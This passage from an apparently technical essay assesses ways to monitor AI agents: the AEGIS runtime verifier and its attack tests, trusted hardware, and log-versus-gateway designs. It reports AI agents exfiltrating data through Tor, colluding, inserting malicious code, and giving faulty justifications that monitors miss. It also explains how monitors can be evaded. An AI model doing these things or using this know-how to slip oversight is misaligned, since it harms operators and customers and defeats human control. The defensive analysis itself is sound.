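3. A central verifier compares the report with the profile. It also issues random challenges to prevent the collector from delaying its reports.
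4. The verifier looks for connections between agents across the cluster. If one agent writes a file and another reads it soon afterwards, it raises an alert about a possible hidden exchange.
5. It records its verdict in a log that reveals tampering, and the cluster's job scheduler carries out the response.

| Violation | Response |
|---|---|
| Minor | Limit the job's processor time and memory |
| Moderate | Remove its access to shared storage |
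| Severe | Suspend the job |
| Critical | End the job and revoke its credentials |

Unlike a launch measurement, this evidence changes with the agent's behavior. It would not have changed in a useful way on Tuesday, though, because the agent edited a file in its permitted folder, used permitted tools, and sent no unusual amount of data. AEGIS would have classified the agent's behavior as compliant with the profile.

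### What the AEGIS tests measured

The researchers ran four classes of attack three times each on a real machine. In three of the classes, the hostile instructions came from shared research data, a temporary folder that another user's job could reach, or a compromised tool. In the fourth, two agents cooperated to move data out. AEGIS detected all 12 attacks, each in the next report after it began. The median delay was half a second because the researchers launched each attack halfway between reports.

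They also replayed fixed records of the attacks with parts of AEGIS switched off.

| Checks in use | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| All | 4 of 4 |
| All except patterns of known hostile instructions | 3 of 4 |
| All except data volume limits | 3 of 4 |
| All except the check for sensitive files | 3 of 4 |
| All except the comparison between agents | 3 of 4 |
| Only the rules about file locations | 0 of 4 |

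The researchers' claim that constraints alone detect 75% of attacks comes from the second row. AEGIS leaves the patterns off by default, so a cluster using the default setting would have missed the compromised tool in this experiment. The last row shows that even the 75% depends on specialised checks as well as a list of permitted files.

Percentages based on four attacks are weak evidence about attacks in general. Each attack in the experiment had a matching specialised check, so removing any one of these checks let exactly one attack through. This shows that every check works as its designers intended. Li and colleagues did not report a test in which an independent attacker studied a profile and tried to stay within it. The example profile lets the coding agent send 5 MB to its model's provider, which is more than enough for an access key, since a key can be as short as 40 characters.

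The same caution applies to the researchers' comparison with other defences, because they chose the attacks and built the versions of those defences that they tested. A network filter, file auditing and a strict sandbox each caught two of the four recorded attacks, while a system that analysed each agent's behaviour separately caught none. Separate analysis plausibly misses cooperation between agents.

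AEGIS raised no false alarms during six harmless workflows with 42 actions in total. These included analysing genetic data, training a model, steering a simulation, and writing a report that came close to its data limit. One workflow used two agents permitted to cooperate. If AEGIS wrongly flagged 5% of harmless actions, it would still have about a 12% chance of raising no false alarms in 42 actions. None of the workflows involved an agent repairing a large codebase, where a single test run may open hundreds of files and start programs the agent has just written. A strict profile could often interrupt that work, but loosening it would let an attacker do more.

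AEGIS also responds after a violation has begun. The attacks in the real-machine tests typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes before detection, but an attacker with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could send 62.5 MB in half a second. Many complete repositories are smaller than that. Reporting ten times a second reduced the median delay to 50 milliseconds and raised the verifier's CPU use from 0.04% to 0.44%. A firewall can block a forbidden connection before any data leaves, so it is better for any rule it can apply. AEGIS is more useful for detecting patterns that emerge from several permitted actions.

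### Who vouches for the collector?

Li and colleagues assume that the kernel, collector and scheduler behind AEGIS's reports are trustworthy. They name no hardware root of trust for the collector, so an administrator could alter it to sign false reports of perfect behaviour. The assumption is reasonable for a university protecting its own cluster from hijacked agents, but not for the coding agent's customer, who wants evidence that the operator can't change.

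Hardware attestation could supply the missing root of trust. Measured boot would cover the kernel and the collector, and the collector would put a hash of its public key into the hardware evidence. The customer could check that evidence at the start and then accept the collector's signed reports throughout the job. The launch measurement would identify the program that watches the agent, though it wouldn't predict what the agent will do. Like the guardrail's wrapper, the collector would need strong protection from both the agent and the operator.

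### Privacy from administrators and from monitors

The collector also has to run in the right place, because a TEE that blocks an administrator's access to the agent blocks the administrator's monitoring software too. AEGIS's probe can monitor an agent's file and network requests because it runs in the kernel that handles them. If the operator moved the agent into a confidential virtual machine, the agent would use that machine's kernel, and a probe on the host could no longer monitor those requests.

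Some monitoring would still work if the sandbox ran in a TEE. AISI's alert came from data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. A host can see such connections without reading a sandbox's memory, so a TEE would probably not have prevented the alert. But AISI then had to review the agents' transcripts to learn what the agents had done. If the transcripts had existed only inside confidential machines, AISI would have needed a way to get them out, and stopping the machines in a hurry might have destroyed the transcripts.

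Confidentiality can protect both honest and harmful customers. If somebody hired the coding agent to attack a third party, a TEE that hid the source code from the operator would also hide the attack. The operator couldn't inspect the job to enforce its rules of use, but an honest customer would object to giving the operator access to everything. Forough and colleagues describe their nine security goals as intentionally narrower than full agent safety. A system could meet all nine and still hide a harmful agent from the people best able to stop it.

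The customer and the operator could agree on a monitor that runs inside the protected machine. It would read the agent's commands and messages but send the operator nothing except an alert when the agent broke a rule. Attestation would let the customer check that the monitor couldn't send anything else, and let the operator check that the customer hadn't removed it. They would still have to agree on the rules, because a monitor that reports every unusual command might reveal the customer's business, while one that reports only proven attacks might not alert the operator until after the harm.

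### Logs inside and barriers outside

A monitor inside the measured boundary can observe the most, but it runs on the same machine as the agent. A barrier outside the boundary is harder for the agent to reach, but it normally observes less and belongs to the operator.

| | Logging inside the measured sandbox | Enforcement outside it |
|---|---|---|
| What it can see | Commands, files and unencrypted messages | Addresses, timing and amounts of data |
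| Effect on a harmful action | Records it | Can block it |
| Threat from the agent | An agent that controls the kernel can falsify new entries | The agent must attack a separate system |
| Threat from the operator | The operator can withhold the log | The operator can change the rules |
| What the customer can verify | Which logging program started | Nothing, unless the barrier has its own evidence |

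The logging program can link its entries with hashes so that an auditor can detect altered or missing ones. It can't force an uncooperative operator to deliver the log, so the customer should have the log sent out regularly and treat a missed delivery as a warning.

A complete log also doesn't help if its reader misjudges it. Järviniemi and colleagues discuss a separate incident in which Mythos 5 gave faulty reasons for believing its actions were acceptable. Anthropic's monitor, which reviews records afterwards, would probably not have flagged the behaviour because the reasons seemed to justify it. In the replays of AISI's incident, models wrote about possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model. A monitor that waited for the agent to express a concern would have missed many of the attacks. A barrier that checks the requested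 action against a fixed rule doesn't have this weakness because it ignores the agent's explanation.

An operator could combine the two approaches by running a gateway in a second confidential virtual machine and making it the sandbox's only route to the network. The gateway would decrypt the agent's requests and apply rules to them, and commands in the sandbox could not reach the gateway's memory. The customer would check attestation evidence from both machines. The host still controls the physical network, so the measured software in the sandbox would have to refuse every connection except the one to the gateway. To get around these controls, a hijacked agent would need to defeat the sandbox's network settings and also either get help from a dishonest host or exploit a flaw in the gateway.

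On Tuesday, the traffic through that gateway would be a few approved downloads, ordinary messages to the model's provider and a proposed fix. The fix without the login check would reach the customer with valid evidence from both machines, but somebody would still have to read it before accepting it. In AISI's incident, a human maintainer examined the malicious code and refused to approve it.
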